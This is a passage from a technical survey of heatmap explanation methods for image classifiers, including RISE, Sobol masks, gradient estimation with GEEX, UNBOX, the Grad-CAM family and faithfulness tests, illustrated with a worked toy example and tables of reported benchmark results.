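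S_i = [(f(A_1) − f(C_1))² + … + (f(A_N) − f(C_N))²] / (2·N·V),

where V is the variance of the output over the masks. This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other region were fixed. It includes the region's interactions with other regions. With d regions, the method takes N·(d + 2) queries. Fel and colleagues used N = 32 and an 11 by 11 grid, which gives 3,936.

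For simplicity, the bird example uses on-off masks again. The indices are 0.975 for the beak, 0 for the empty cell and 0.014 for each water cell. The empty cell gets exactly zero, even with few masks, because changing it never changes the output. But squaring removes the sign, so the water looks like weak support for "bird", and the map for "fish" is identical. A signed version hides each region one more time and makes its index negative if the class probability rises.

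The table compares deletion scores on 2,000 ImageNet images. Integrated gradients is a method that averages gradients between a baseline and the image.

| Network | RISE, 8,000 queries | Sobol, 3,936 queries | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.123 |
| VGG-16 | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| EfficientNet | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
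| MobileNetV2 | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.093 |

The Sobol method beats RISE on all four networks with half the queries. On ResNet50V2, its score was still 0.123 with 1,968 queries but worsened to 0.151 with 492. Its heatmaps also stabilize with fewer queries. On EfficientNet, its ranking of regions after 7,000 queries had a correlation of 0.97 with its ranking after 10,000, compared with 0.73 for RISE. Two RISE heatmaps of the same image may therefore differ noticeably, even though Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE's average scores hardly changed between runs.

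With read access to one layer, Score-CAM would need 512 masks for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50, and EBAnO only 54 blurred images. The masks would also come from the network's own features. This could matter in medicine, since *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that random masks may not match realistic regions of tissue.

It is less clear that masks made from a layer's activations make a heatmap more faithful. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control. If a method with internal access does no better than RISE, that access has not made its heatmaps more faithful. SIDU, which makes its masks from activations, beat RISE only narrowly on ImageNet. By this standard, reading the layer seems to reduce the number of queries more than it improves faithfulness.

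### Estimating gradients from queries

Masks of this kind give coarse heatmaps. Gradients can give a value for every pixel, and a user can estimate them without a backward pass. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, both use the likelihood-ratio method. The explainer adds random noise z_i to all the pixels of the image x, queries the classifier, and multiplies the output by the noise. Averaging over n noisy copies gives

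gradient ≈ [f(x + z_1)·z_1 + … + f(x + z_n)·z_n] / (n·σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If brightening a pixel raises the output, high outputs tend to coincide with positive noise in that pixel, so its average is positive. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected result is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image. It approaches the gradient at the image itself as the noise shrinks.

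Smaller noise, however, makes the estimate less stable. If g_i is the true gradient for pixel i, Zhang and colleagues' derivation gives

variance ≈ [f(x)²/σ² + 2·g_i² + the sum of g_k² over all other pixels k] / n.

The first term grows as σ shrinks. The last term grows with the number of pixels that affect the output, because the noise in all of them disturbs the estimate for pixel i.

The bird image has eight pixel values, counting both colour planes. If the explainer uses the log-odds as the output and noise with σ = 0.5, it needs about 2,600 queries to reduce the standard error for a water pixel to half the size of that pixel's gradient, which is −0.125. Changing the eight values one at a time would give the exact answer in nine queries. Subtracting the original output from every noisy output removes the first term of the variance and reduces the 2,600 queries to about 280. Cai and Wunder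 achieve the same cancellation by pairing each noise pattern with its negative.

### GEEX

Saturation can make even an exact gradient misleading. GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), Cai and Wunder's method, therefore estimates integrated gradients:

attribution = (x − x_b) · (average gradient on the straight line from x_b to x),

where x_b is a baseline image. The attributions of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x_b). Each query takes a random point on the line and adds random noise, so the same queries serve both to estimate the gradient and to average it along the line.

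With enough queries and a black baseline, GEEX would give the bird image the values (0.423, 0, −0.053, −0.053). They add up to 0.318, the rise in p(bird) from 0.5 to 0.818. A value of zero means no effect here, unlike in RISE.

Cai and Wunder used 5,000 queries per image. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured the average share of confidence that the classifier lost, so a higher score is better.

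| Images and replacement for removed pixels | GEEX | Integrated gradients | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.309 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), black | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet, blurred image | 0.795 | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet, random noise | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.743 |

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that black-box explanations become "as good as white-box", holds for the two datasets of 28 by 28 greyscale images, where GEEX made more than six queries per pixel. GEEX does worse than integrated gradients on the ImageNet classifier, whose input images have about 268,000 values, more than 50 for each query. Cai and Wunder show that this gap narrows with more queries. Replacing removed pixels with blurred ones also suits GEEX and integrated gradients better than RISE, because both used the blurred image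 as their baseline.

For ImageNet, Cai and Wunder also blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together. This disrupts local patterns more easily, but it violates the estimator's assumption that each pixel's noise is independent. They describe this as a trade-off between usefulness and correctness.

### How close the estimates come to true gradients

Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates directly with gradients from backpropagation, using cosine similarity, with 100 per cent as a perfect match.

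| Noisy copies | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the true gradient | 2.6% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 11.4% | 20.5% |

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each one in turn would take about 150,000 queries and give a nearly exact gradient, if the interface returned probabilities to enough decimal places. That is only about one and a half times the 100,000 copies that reached 20.5 per cent.

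Adding noise to one random rectangular block of the image at a time raised the similarity to 38.5 per cent for the smallest blocks, a tenth of the image's size. But Zhang and colleagues' proof that blocks reduce the variance assumes that each pixel is noisy in as many copies as when noise covers the whole image. If each block covers a tenth of the pixels, meeting that assumption takes ten times as many queries.

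Despite the low similarity, heatmaps made from the estimates scored better on both deletion and insertion than those made from the true gradients, for four gradient methods on four networks. With integrated gradients on ResNet-18, deletion improved from 11.9 to 10.3 per cent and insertion from 62.2 to 64.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the noise's smoothing effect, which is plausible because the estimator targets an average over noisy images. The results also mean that a good deletion score is no evidence that the queries have recovered the gradient.

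The method may also need many queries. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 copies and 50 steps for integrated gradients. If each step had its own copies, one heatmap would take at least 50,000 queries.

By contrast, about 2,000 suitable images are enough to recover the weight differences in a ResNet-50's final layer if we can read its last convolutional layer. These differences work for all later images, whereas GEEX starts again with each one. GEEX's maps are more detailed, though. On Fashion-MNIST, maps from both GEEX and integrated gradients suggested that the classifier tells trousers from dresses by the gap between the legs. RISE's blurrier maps didn't show this. Maps made from a 7 by 7 layer would probably miss such details too.

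### UNBOX: describing a class in words

Heatmaps explain one image at a time. *UNBOX*, from March 2026, instead searches for words that describe what raises a class's probability, without any images from the user. The search starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object". A diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell, generates an image, and the classifier returns the probability of the target class. A program compares this probability with a moving average of earlier ones and selects a standard instruction, such as continuing in the same direction with small adjustments. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, turns the instruction into suggested edits and then, in a second role, rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.

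The program also keeps the prompts that scored well. It splits them into words, has the diffusion model generate an image for each meaningful word, and keeps the five words whose images get the highest class probabilities. The search stops when the classifier assigns ten images in a row to the target class, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 graphics processors, so one class can take more than four hours.

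The researchers tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50 and a transformer, ViT-B/16. They compared it with CLIPDissect and WWW, which label individual neurons using the network's weights and a set of images, and with DEXTER, which needs the weights but no images. The table shows how close in meaning each method's words were to the class name and to common words in captions of the training images.

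| Method | ResNet-50: class name | ResNet-50: captions | ViT: class name | ViT: captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX came second on ResNet-50 and first on ViT, though it had the least access to the model. It did less well when the researchers matched the words to validation images. It scored 0.56 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.85 for CLIPDissect and 0.66 for WWW, and 0.43 on ViT, compared with 0.63 for WWW.

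### What UNBOX inherits from its models

Similarity to the class name doesn't show that the classifier uses the thing named. The small bird network can't detect fish, only water. Suppose the prompt "fish" produces an image with a dark fish in the top left cell and water in the other three. The network gives this image a p(fish) of 0.679, so UNBOX could keep "fish" as a description and get a perfect score for it. The water is in the image only because the diffusion model has learned that fish and water go together.

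The language model adds its own associations and can suggest only things it can name. *UNBOX* reports a failure on the class "howler monkey", where the classifier seems to depend on textures of dense foliage that are hard to describe. It also argues that a low similarity score may reveal a real bias in the classifier rather than a failure of the method. That is possible, but it means that neither a high nor a low score shows whether the description is right.

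Waterbirds provides a better test because its bias is known. Most of its land birds appear against land backgrounds and most of its water birds against water. Starting from "a picture of a bird", UNBOX found "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. The researchers used such words to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.6 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent after ordinary training and 89.9 per cent with the true group labels.

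The words were therefore useful, but they may reflect what the diffusion model tends to draw rather than what the classifier responds to. In this test, a third model, LLaVA, described the high-scoring images, and the researchers ranked its words by frequency. A diffusion model asked for a duck will often add a pond, even if the classifier doesn't respond to water. Generating water birds on land and checking whether the probability falls would show whether it does. Retraining also required the training images, so an outsider could use UNBOX to look for a bias but not to correct it in this way.

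Read access to one layer would help show how the classifier reached its answer. For the "fish" image, the activation maps would show the water channel active in three cells and no activity where the fish is. *UNBOX* itself uses more than the outputs to illustrate misleading cues, such as water and waves for the class "snorkel". It uses Grad-CAM to show where in the generated images the classifier responded. A user with only the outputs could run RISE on those images instead, but this would take several thousand more queries per image.

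## Grad-CAM: using gradients and full access

RISE and GEEX need thousands of queries per image, partly because their users can't backpropagate through the network. A developer with full access can use one backward pass to compute the gradient of a class score with respect to every activation in a layer. Grad-CAM turns these gradients into channel weights. It extends the original CAM method, which takes its weights directly from the network.

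### Weights from the final layer

In some networks, average pooling feeds a single linear layer, whose weights already specify how much each channel counts towards each class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used them to build a heatmap:

CAM_c = w_c1·A_1 + w_c2·A_2 + … + w_cK·A_K.

For "bird", the weights are 2 and 0.5, so the map is (8, 0, 1, 1). Its average is 2.5, which equals the bird logit. The map therefore divides the logit, apart from any constant term, among the positions.

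Many networks of the time ended in several dense layers instead. Zhou and colleagues replaced these with a new convolutional layer, pooling and one linear layer, and retrained the networks on ImageNet. The share of images whose top label was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGG and from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9 per cent. The maps located objects well for networks trained without bounding boxes. But they explained the altered networks, so they are little help to someone who has to explain the original.

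### Gradients in place of weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made the alteration unnecessary. If the layer has Z positions, the weight of channel k is the average slope of the logit over those positions:

α_ck = (1/Z) × the sum over all positions of ∂z_c/∂A_k(position)

heatmap = ReLU(α_c1·A_1 + α_c2·A_2 + …).

The derivative ∂z_c/∂A_k(position) is the rate at which the logit changes with that one activation. Grad-CAM works with any tail that has usable gradients, including VGG-16's dense layers.

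When average pooling feeds one linear layer, Grad-CAM and CAM agree. The logit depends only on each channel's average, so raising any one activation in channel k by 1 raises the logit by w_ck/Z. This slope is the same at every position, so its average is also w_ck/Z. Grad-CAM's map is therefore CAM's map divided by Z, and rescaling both to a common range removes the difference. In the example, Z is 4, the weights are 0.5 and 0.125, and the map is (2, 0, 0.25, 0.25).

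On VGG-16, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had an error rate of 56.5 per cent, against 57.2 for CAM on the altered network. Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to find a bias in a classifier they had trained on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training set, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Adding male nurses and female doctors, while keeping the number of images per class the same, raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 82 to 90 per cent.

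### Two answers about the water

Grad-CAM's positive weight for the water channel means that water supports "bird" slightly. Taking gradients of the probability instead reverses this. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that, before ReLU, the probability map is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps:

E_c(probability) = p_c × the sum over other classes k of p_k × (E_c(logit) − E_k(logit)).

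With two classes, each weight is the log-odds weight multiplied by p(bird) × p(fish) = 0.149. The beak's weight is therefore 0.149 × 0.5 = 0.075, and the water's is 0.149 × (0.125 − 0.25) = −0.019.

| Score explained | Weights (beak, water) | Map before ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Bird logit | +0.5, +0.125 | (2, 0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Fish logit | 0, +0.25 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Probability of bird | +0.075, −0.019 | (0.298, 0, −0.037, −0.037) |
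| Log-odds of bird against fish | +0.5, −0.125 | (2, 0, −0.25, −0.25) |

Both maps are right about the water, because it raises the bird logit but raises the fish logit twice as fast. The logit map shows what raises the score for "bird" regardless of the other classes, while the probability map shows what favors "bird" over them. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as the difference between "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?".

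The choice between logit and probability gradients matters if a user wants evidence against a class, which Selvaraju and colleagues find by reversing the sign of the gradients before ReLU. For "bird", reversing the probability gradients gives a map that highlights the water, but reversing the logit gradients gives an empty map, because neither channel lowers the bird logit.

Logits also have an arbitrary part, since adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this to alter a VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. The output probabilities stayed the same, but the logit-based Grad-CAM maps moved to the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". The probability-based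 maps didn't change. Further training wouldn't undo the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

That is a strong argument against using a logit map to explain a prediction, but the map can still be useful for finding an object that the classifier has ruled out. In one adversarial image from Selvaraju and colleagues, the probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the logit map still highlighted the dog.

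### Finer-CAM and the nearest rival

Related species share most of their features, so their logit maps can look almost identical. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, give the example of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. Grad-CAM highlights the blue body for both, although the wings are what distinguish them. Finer-CAM therefore takes the gradient of a difference,

z_c − γ·z_d,

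where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. With γ = 0 this is ordinary Grad-CAM. With γ = 1 it explains the log-odds of the two classes, which for the bird image gives the last row of the table. At the default, γ = 0.6, the water's weight is 0.125 − 0.6 × 0.25 = −0.025. Its sign changes at γ = 0.5, so a user who adjusts γ for a clearer picture may also change whether the water counts for or against "bird".

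Any γ below 1 also leaves part of the arbitrary shift in the difference. At the default γ, 40 per cent of any constant added to every logit remains. Setting γ to 1 removes the shift entirely.

The probability map also compares classes, but weights each other class by its probability. If a classifier gives 0.6 to bird, 0.3 to fish and 0.1 to boat, the map for bird weights the comparison with fish three times as much as the one with boat. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) found that taking gradients after softmax also worked with transformers and two other explanation methods, though some methods need changes such as removing a ReLU.

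Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM by hiding the top 5 per cent of pixels and measuring how much further confidence in the target class fell than confidence in its closest rival. By default, Finer-CAM averages the weights from comparisons with the three most similar classes.

| Rival used on Birds-525 | Relative drop (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Grad-CAM) | 0.174 | 0.079 |
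| Second most likely class | 0.198 | 0.079 |
| Third most likely class | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| Fourth most likely class | 0.174 | 0.081 |
| Three similar classes together | 0.192 | 0.076 |

The gain disappears by the fourth most likely class, so the comparison helps only when the other class is a close rival. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing with the second most likely class directly optimises the relative drop. The share of the heatmap inside a box around the object is a less circular measure. It rose from 58.2 to 62.9 per cent on another set of bird photographs, but only from 56.1 to 56.5 per cent on cars.

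Finer-CAM's comparison between classes doesn't require gradients. If γ = 1 and the tail is linear, someone can draw the same map by recovering the final layer's weight differences from recorded activations and probabilities.

### Saturation and noise

The main objection to gradients is that they describe only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the beak contributed 2·min(a1, 0.8) to the bird logit instead of 2·a1. The bird image has a1 = 1, so a slight change in a1 has no effect on the logit, and Grad-CAM gives the beak's channel a weight of zero. Yet removing the beak lowers the logit by 1.6, which Ablation-CAM would detect.

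Averaging gradients along a path from a blank image solves the problem but requires more passes through the network. From a1 = 0 to a1 = 1, the slope is 2 for the first 80 per cent of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.6. Integrated Grad-CAM uses such a path. Eshghi and colleagues note that its results depend on the choice of path.

Softmax also saturates. If the beak were five times as bright, p(bird) would be 0.99993 and the probability gradients would be about 2,000 times smaller. Rescaling the map would restore it here, but in extreme cases rounding errors interfere. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that a ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not.

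To fix this, Cai explains the sum of the logit and the log probability. This avoids the vanishing gradient, but the weights for the bird image are 0.591 and 0.102, so the water again counts in favour of "bird". The gradient of the log-odds against one rival class has neither problem, because softmax cancels out of it.

Studies disagree on whether to use logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, especially for methods that average gradients along a path, but suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because the gradients of probabilities can vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite, with CAM methods doing better on probabilities and path methods doing better on logits. The mathematics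 shows what explaining each score means, but not which score gives better benchmark results.

Gradients can also be noisy. A tiny change in the image can switch a ReLU on or off, making the gradient jump while the output barely changes. Averaging over positions smooths out some of this noise but also discards real differences between positions. If a channel raises the class score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, Grad-CAM gives it a weight of zero. HiResCAM, a variant that Cai describes, keeps a separate gradient for each position. The two methods give the same map when average pooling feeds a linear layer.

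### One forward and one backward pass

Speed is the strongest argument for using gradients. Cai reports that explaining all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on a ResNet-50 took 30 minutes with Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours with Score-CAM, or about 0.04 seconds per image compared with at least 2.3. Grad-CAM's backward pass only has to run from the output to the chosen layer.

Grad-CAM needs another backward pass for each additional class, whereas one set of Score-CAM queries covers every class. Grad-CAM would still usually be faster, since people rarely want heatmaps for hundreds of classes. ReciproCAM's timings showed that a method can also be fast without gradients.

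Second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change, seem to add little at the last convolutional layer. Cai's ShapleyCAM uses them as well as the gradients. Its ADCC was 78.77, against 78.64 for Grad-CAM, and it took 40 minutes on the same images.

### Fusion-CAM

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fusion-CAM* that gradient maps find the most distinctive parts of an object but are noisy and incomplete, while maps from masked images cover the object but blur its boundaries.

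Fusion-CAM starts by deleting the lowest 10 per cent of values in a Grad-CAM map. It then adds a Score-CAM map, weighting each of the two by the class score when only the region it highlights is visible, minus the score of a black image. Finally, it weights the combined map in the same way and merges it with the weighted Score-CAM map, pixel by pixel. If the two values at a pixel are L1 and L2,

S = 1 − |L1 − L2|

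result = S × max(L1, L2) + (1 − S) × (L1 + L2)/2.

Values of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.795, close to the larger, while 0.8 and 0 give 0.48. If only one map marks a pixel, the pixel therefore keeps more than half its brightness. The combined value is never below the average of the two.

The table gives results for 2,000 images on a ResNet-50.

| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per map |
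|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.3% | 30.2% | 61.2 | 18.2 | 0.028 |
| Score-CAM | 20.1% | 32.9% | 64.9 | 21.1 | 4.036 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.3% | 42.3% | 67.1 | 19.3 | 4.219 |

Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps, without any of the other steps, gave an Average Drop of 18.0 per cent, better than either map alone. This suggests that each map contains useful regions the other misses. The deletion and insertion scores are consistent with this, since Grad-CAM is better at finding pixels whose removal weakens the prediction and Score-CAM is better at finding pixels that restore it.

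However, the deletion result holds only for ImageNet. On PASCAL VOC and four collections of plant photographs, Score-CAM had the better deletion score too. Fusion-CAM also leads on Average Drop partly because it sets its weights with almost the same test and tends to enlarge the bright area. Dekdegue and colleagues don't report how much of the image each method highlights. There is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of map make different mistakes than that their mistakes are opposites. Combining the maps also requires gradients and takes as long as Score-CAM.

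### Following a contribution through several layers

Each of these heatmaps describes a single layer. With full access, it is also possible to trace an effect from the pixels through successive layers. Suppose an earlier "edge" channel supplied all the activity in both the beak and water maps. It would add 2 to the log-odds of bird against fish through the beak channel and subtract 0.5 through the water channel. The last layer alone doesn't show that both effects have the same source. Switching off the edge channel gives only their total, 1.5, while multiplying the slopes along each path gives the two effects separately.

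In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied this idea throughout a ResNet-50. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they used integrated gradients with ten steps to estimate how much each channel added to or subtracted from the logit of the top class. They then trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, without class labels. This small network rebuilds each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, or modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

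At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and they became more concentrated with depth. A channel can thus be highly active but contribute little to the prediction. In early layers, channels that added a lot to the logit at some positions also tended to subtract a lot at others. This tendency weakened with depth.

Melander and colleagues then tested the modes by switching channels off. For the class "black widow", they used the two modes most correlated with the class to select 2 per cent of the layer's channels. When they removed these channels, the network largely lost its ability to recognise black widows, while its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only these channels, the network could recognise little else. Across all 1,000 classes, modes built from contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than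 modes built from activations.

To find what a mode responds to, the researchers traced its effect on the output back to the pixels. They multiplied the gradient of the output with respect to each of the mode's channels by the gradient of that channel with respect to each pixel, and by the pixel's value. Two modes from the seventh layer, both correlated with "violin", responded to features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. A Grad-CAM map could highlight the same areas, but it wouldn't show which group of channels responded to them.

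Computing the contributions for all 16 blocks took about four hours on one graphics card, and training an autoencoder took three to seven minutes per layer. The choice of target also matters here, because the water contributes positively to the "bird" logit. Melander and colleagues also tried a contrastive target and found similarly concentrated contributions. But they built their main modes from positive contributions only, which excludes evidence against a class.

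The activation modes ignore the output entirely, so comparing them with the contribution modes doesn't show that gradients are essential. But the contribution modes had their clearest advantage in the middle of the network. An explainer can't recover the weights there from activations and probabilities, because too many nonlinear steps remain before the output.

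## Tests of whether one-layer heatmaps are faithful

Nobody knows exactly which parts of an image a trained classifier uses, so most heatmap scores rely on a substitute, such as human annotations or the effect of masking. A stricter test applies the heatmap method to a classifier that provably can't use some part of the image. Any heatmap that highlights that part is wrong, even if it scores well on other tests.

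### A classifier that can't see the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built such a classifier from VGG-16. They removed the last pooling step, so the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid. The dense layer after it has a separate weight for every channel at every position. They held the weights for the bottom nine rows of the grid at zero throughout training, so nothing in those rows can reach the output.

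The top five rows also respond to pixels well below them, so most of the image can still affect the classifier's output. Tracing the connections back to the pixels shows that only a strip 54 pixels high along the bottom, 24 per cent of the image, has no effect. The network is still a realistic classifier, since it classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the zeroed weights.

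The researchers made two sets of 100 test images. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one above the other. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For STACK-GEN, they asked an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the result so that the lower animal lay mostly in the unseen strip.

They scored each heatmap by dividing the L2 norm of its values in the strip by the L2 norm of the whole heatmap. The table gives this ratio multiplied by 100. A faithful heatmap would score 0 and a uniform one 49.

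| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlights the strip to some extent. Avoiding gradients helps little, since Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM score only slightly better than Grad-CAM and the scores vary widely between images. Eigen-CAM does worse than a uniform heatmap. It can't detect the zeroed weights because they are all in the tail, which it doesn't use.

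*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, by the same three researchers, appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the AI conference IJCAI with the same results.

### One weight for every position

The heatmaps highlight the unseen lower animal because most CAM methods give each channel a single weight. For example, a channel that responds to fur is active over both animals, because a convolutional layer applies the same kernel everywhere. The tail uses the activity over the upper animal, so the channel gets a positive weight. The method then multiplies the channel's whole activation map by that weight, including the part over the lower animal.

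The bird network shows the same error if its tail uses only the top row of cells. Suppose each unit of activation in a top cell of the beak map adds 0.5 to the log-odds of bird against fish, and the bottom cells add nothing. An image with beaks in the top left and bottom left cells has the beak map (4, 0, 4, 0) and a p(bird) of 0.881, but only the upper beak contributes to that probability.

| Method | Upper beak (used) | Lower beak (not used) |
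|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the log-odds | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4 | 4 |
| HiResCAM on the log-odds | 2 | 0 |
| ReciproCAM minus the blank layer | 0.381 | 0 |

HiResCAM gets this right because it multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, and the gradient is zero in the bottom row. ReciproCAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test, gets it right without gradients. When it keeps only the lower beak, the later layers give the same output as they do for a blank layer. EBAnO would probably fail, even though it doesn't weight channels. The two beaks have identical activations, so EBAnO clusters them into one region and blurs both at once.

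The size of the error depends on the tail. VGG-16's dense layers can give each position a different weight. A ResNet averages each map before its final linear layer, so all positions in a map have the same weight, and using one weight per map causes no error at the last convolutional layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNet-like networks to future work.

### One patch for every position

HiResCAM scores perfectly but makes the opposite mistake, leaving out pixels that the classifier can use. Software enlarges the 14 by 14 grid as if each position stood for the 16 by 16 pixels beneath it. The bottom nine rows have zero gradient, so the enlarged heatmap is blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image. But only 24 per cent of the image can't affect the classifier, so HiResCAM can't show any evidence in the remaining 37 per cent. ReciproCAM would have the same problem.

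The mismatch is worse when each position draws on the whole image. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks. One of the networks, EfficientViT-B2, is a transformer with an efficient form of attention that lets every position collect information from the whole image. Only 27 per cent of its Grad-CAM heatmap lay on the object, compared with 58 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 18 per cent expected from a random map. The final layer still had a 7 by 7 grid, but the positions no longer corresponded closely to patches of the image.

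### What the theorem proves

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about Grad-CAM on a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with ReLU, a max pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block, and a single linear layer. The linear layer ignores the lower half of the pooled maps, and all other weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. With V channels, where V is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

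((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖.

Here h and w are the height and width of the activation maps, h′ and w′ are their height and width after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch beneath the position. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, in both the ignored and visible halves.

The random weights in the theorem are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at a position is also equally likely to be either before the final ReLU. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every such network produces a false highlight at a given position. It also covers only untrained networks, so the evidence for trained ones comes from the experiment.

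### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM is usually applied at the last convolutional layer, while many other gradient methods trace the output back to the pixels. Grad-CAM's task is easier because a deep layer has already turned pixels into features related to the classes. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) therefore applied each method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18.

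The test images were 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. In the GridPG test, the four photographs show different classes. The score is the share of a heatmap's positive values that falls on the photograph of the class being explained, so a uniform heatmap scores 25 per cent.

The network can still use all four photographs in GridPG. If two of them show similar dogs, features of one may raise the score for the other, and a heatmap that marks both could be correct. A second test, DiFull, rules this out. It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification head, the part that turns the maps into class scores. The class score for one photograph therefore can't depend on the other three. One class appears twice, at the top left and bottom right, to catch methods that highlight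 every instance of it.

At the input, the gradient methods did poorly on GridPG, with positive values almost as common outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last layer, two of them, integrated gradients and input times gradient, did about as well as Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's apparent lead over these two came almost entirely from the choice of layer. RISE did badly at every layer, but Rao and colleagues gave it only 1,000 masks, a quarter or less of the number its inventors used.

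The methods rank differently on DiFull. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM did worse than on GridPG because they highlighted both copies of the repeated class. Input times gradient was almost perfect. At the last convolutional layer, it is the same calculation as HiResCAM apart from the final ReLU, so the two experiments agree. Hiding one block at a time also worked well, because hiding a disconnected photograph can't change the score.

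These results suggest that much of Grad-CAM's ability to locate a class comes from reading a deep layer rather than from its particular use of gradients. That is encouraging for someone who can read such a layer but can't compute gradients. Blurring a pixel-level map can also improve localization. When Rao and colleagues applied a wide enough blur to integrated gradients maps on VGG11, the maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. The two methods' scores also became more similar across images, with their rank correlation rising from 0.34 to 0.80.

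### Later comparisons

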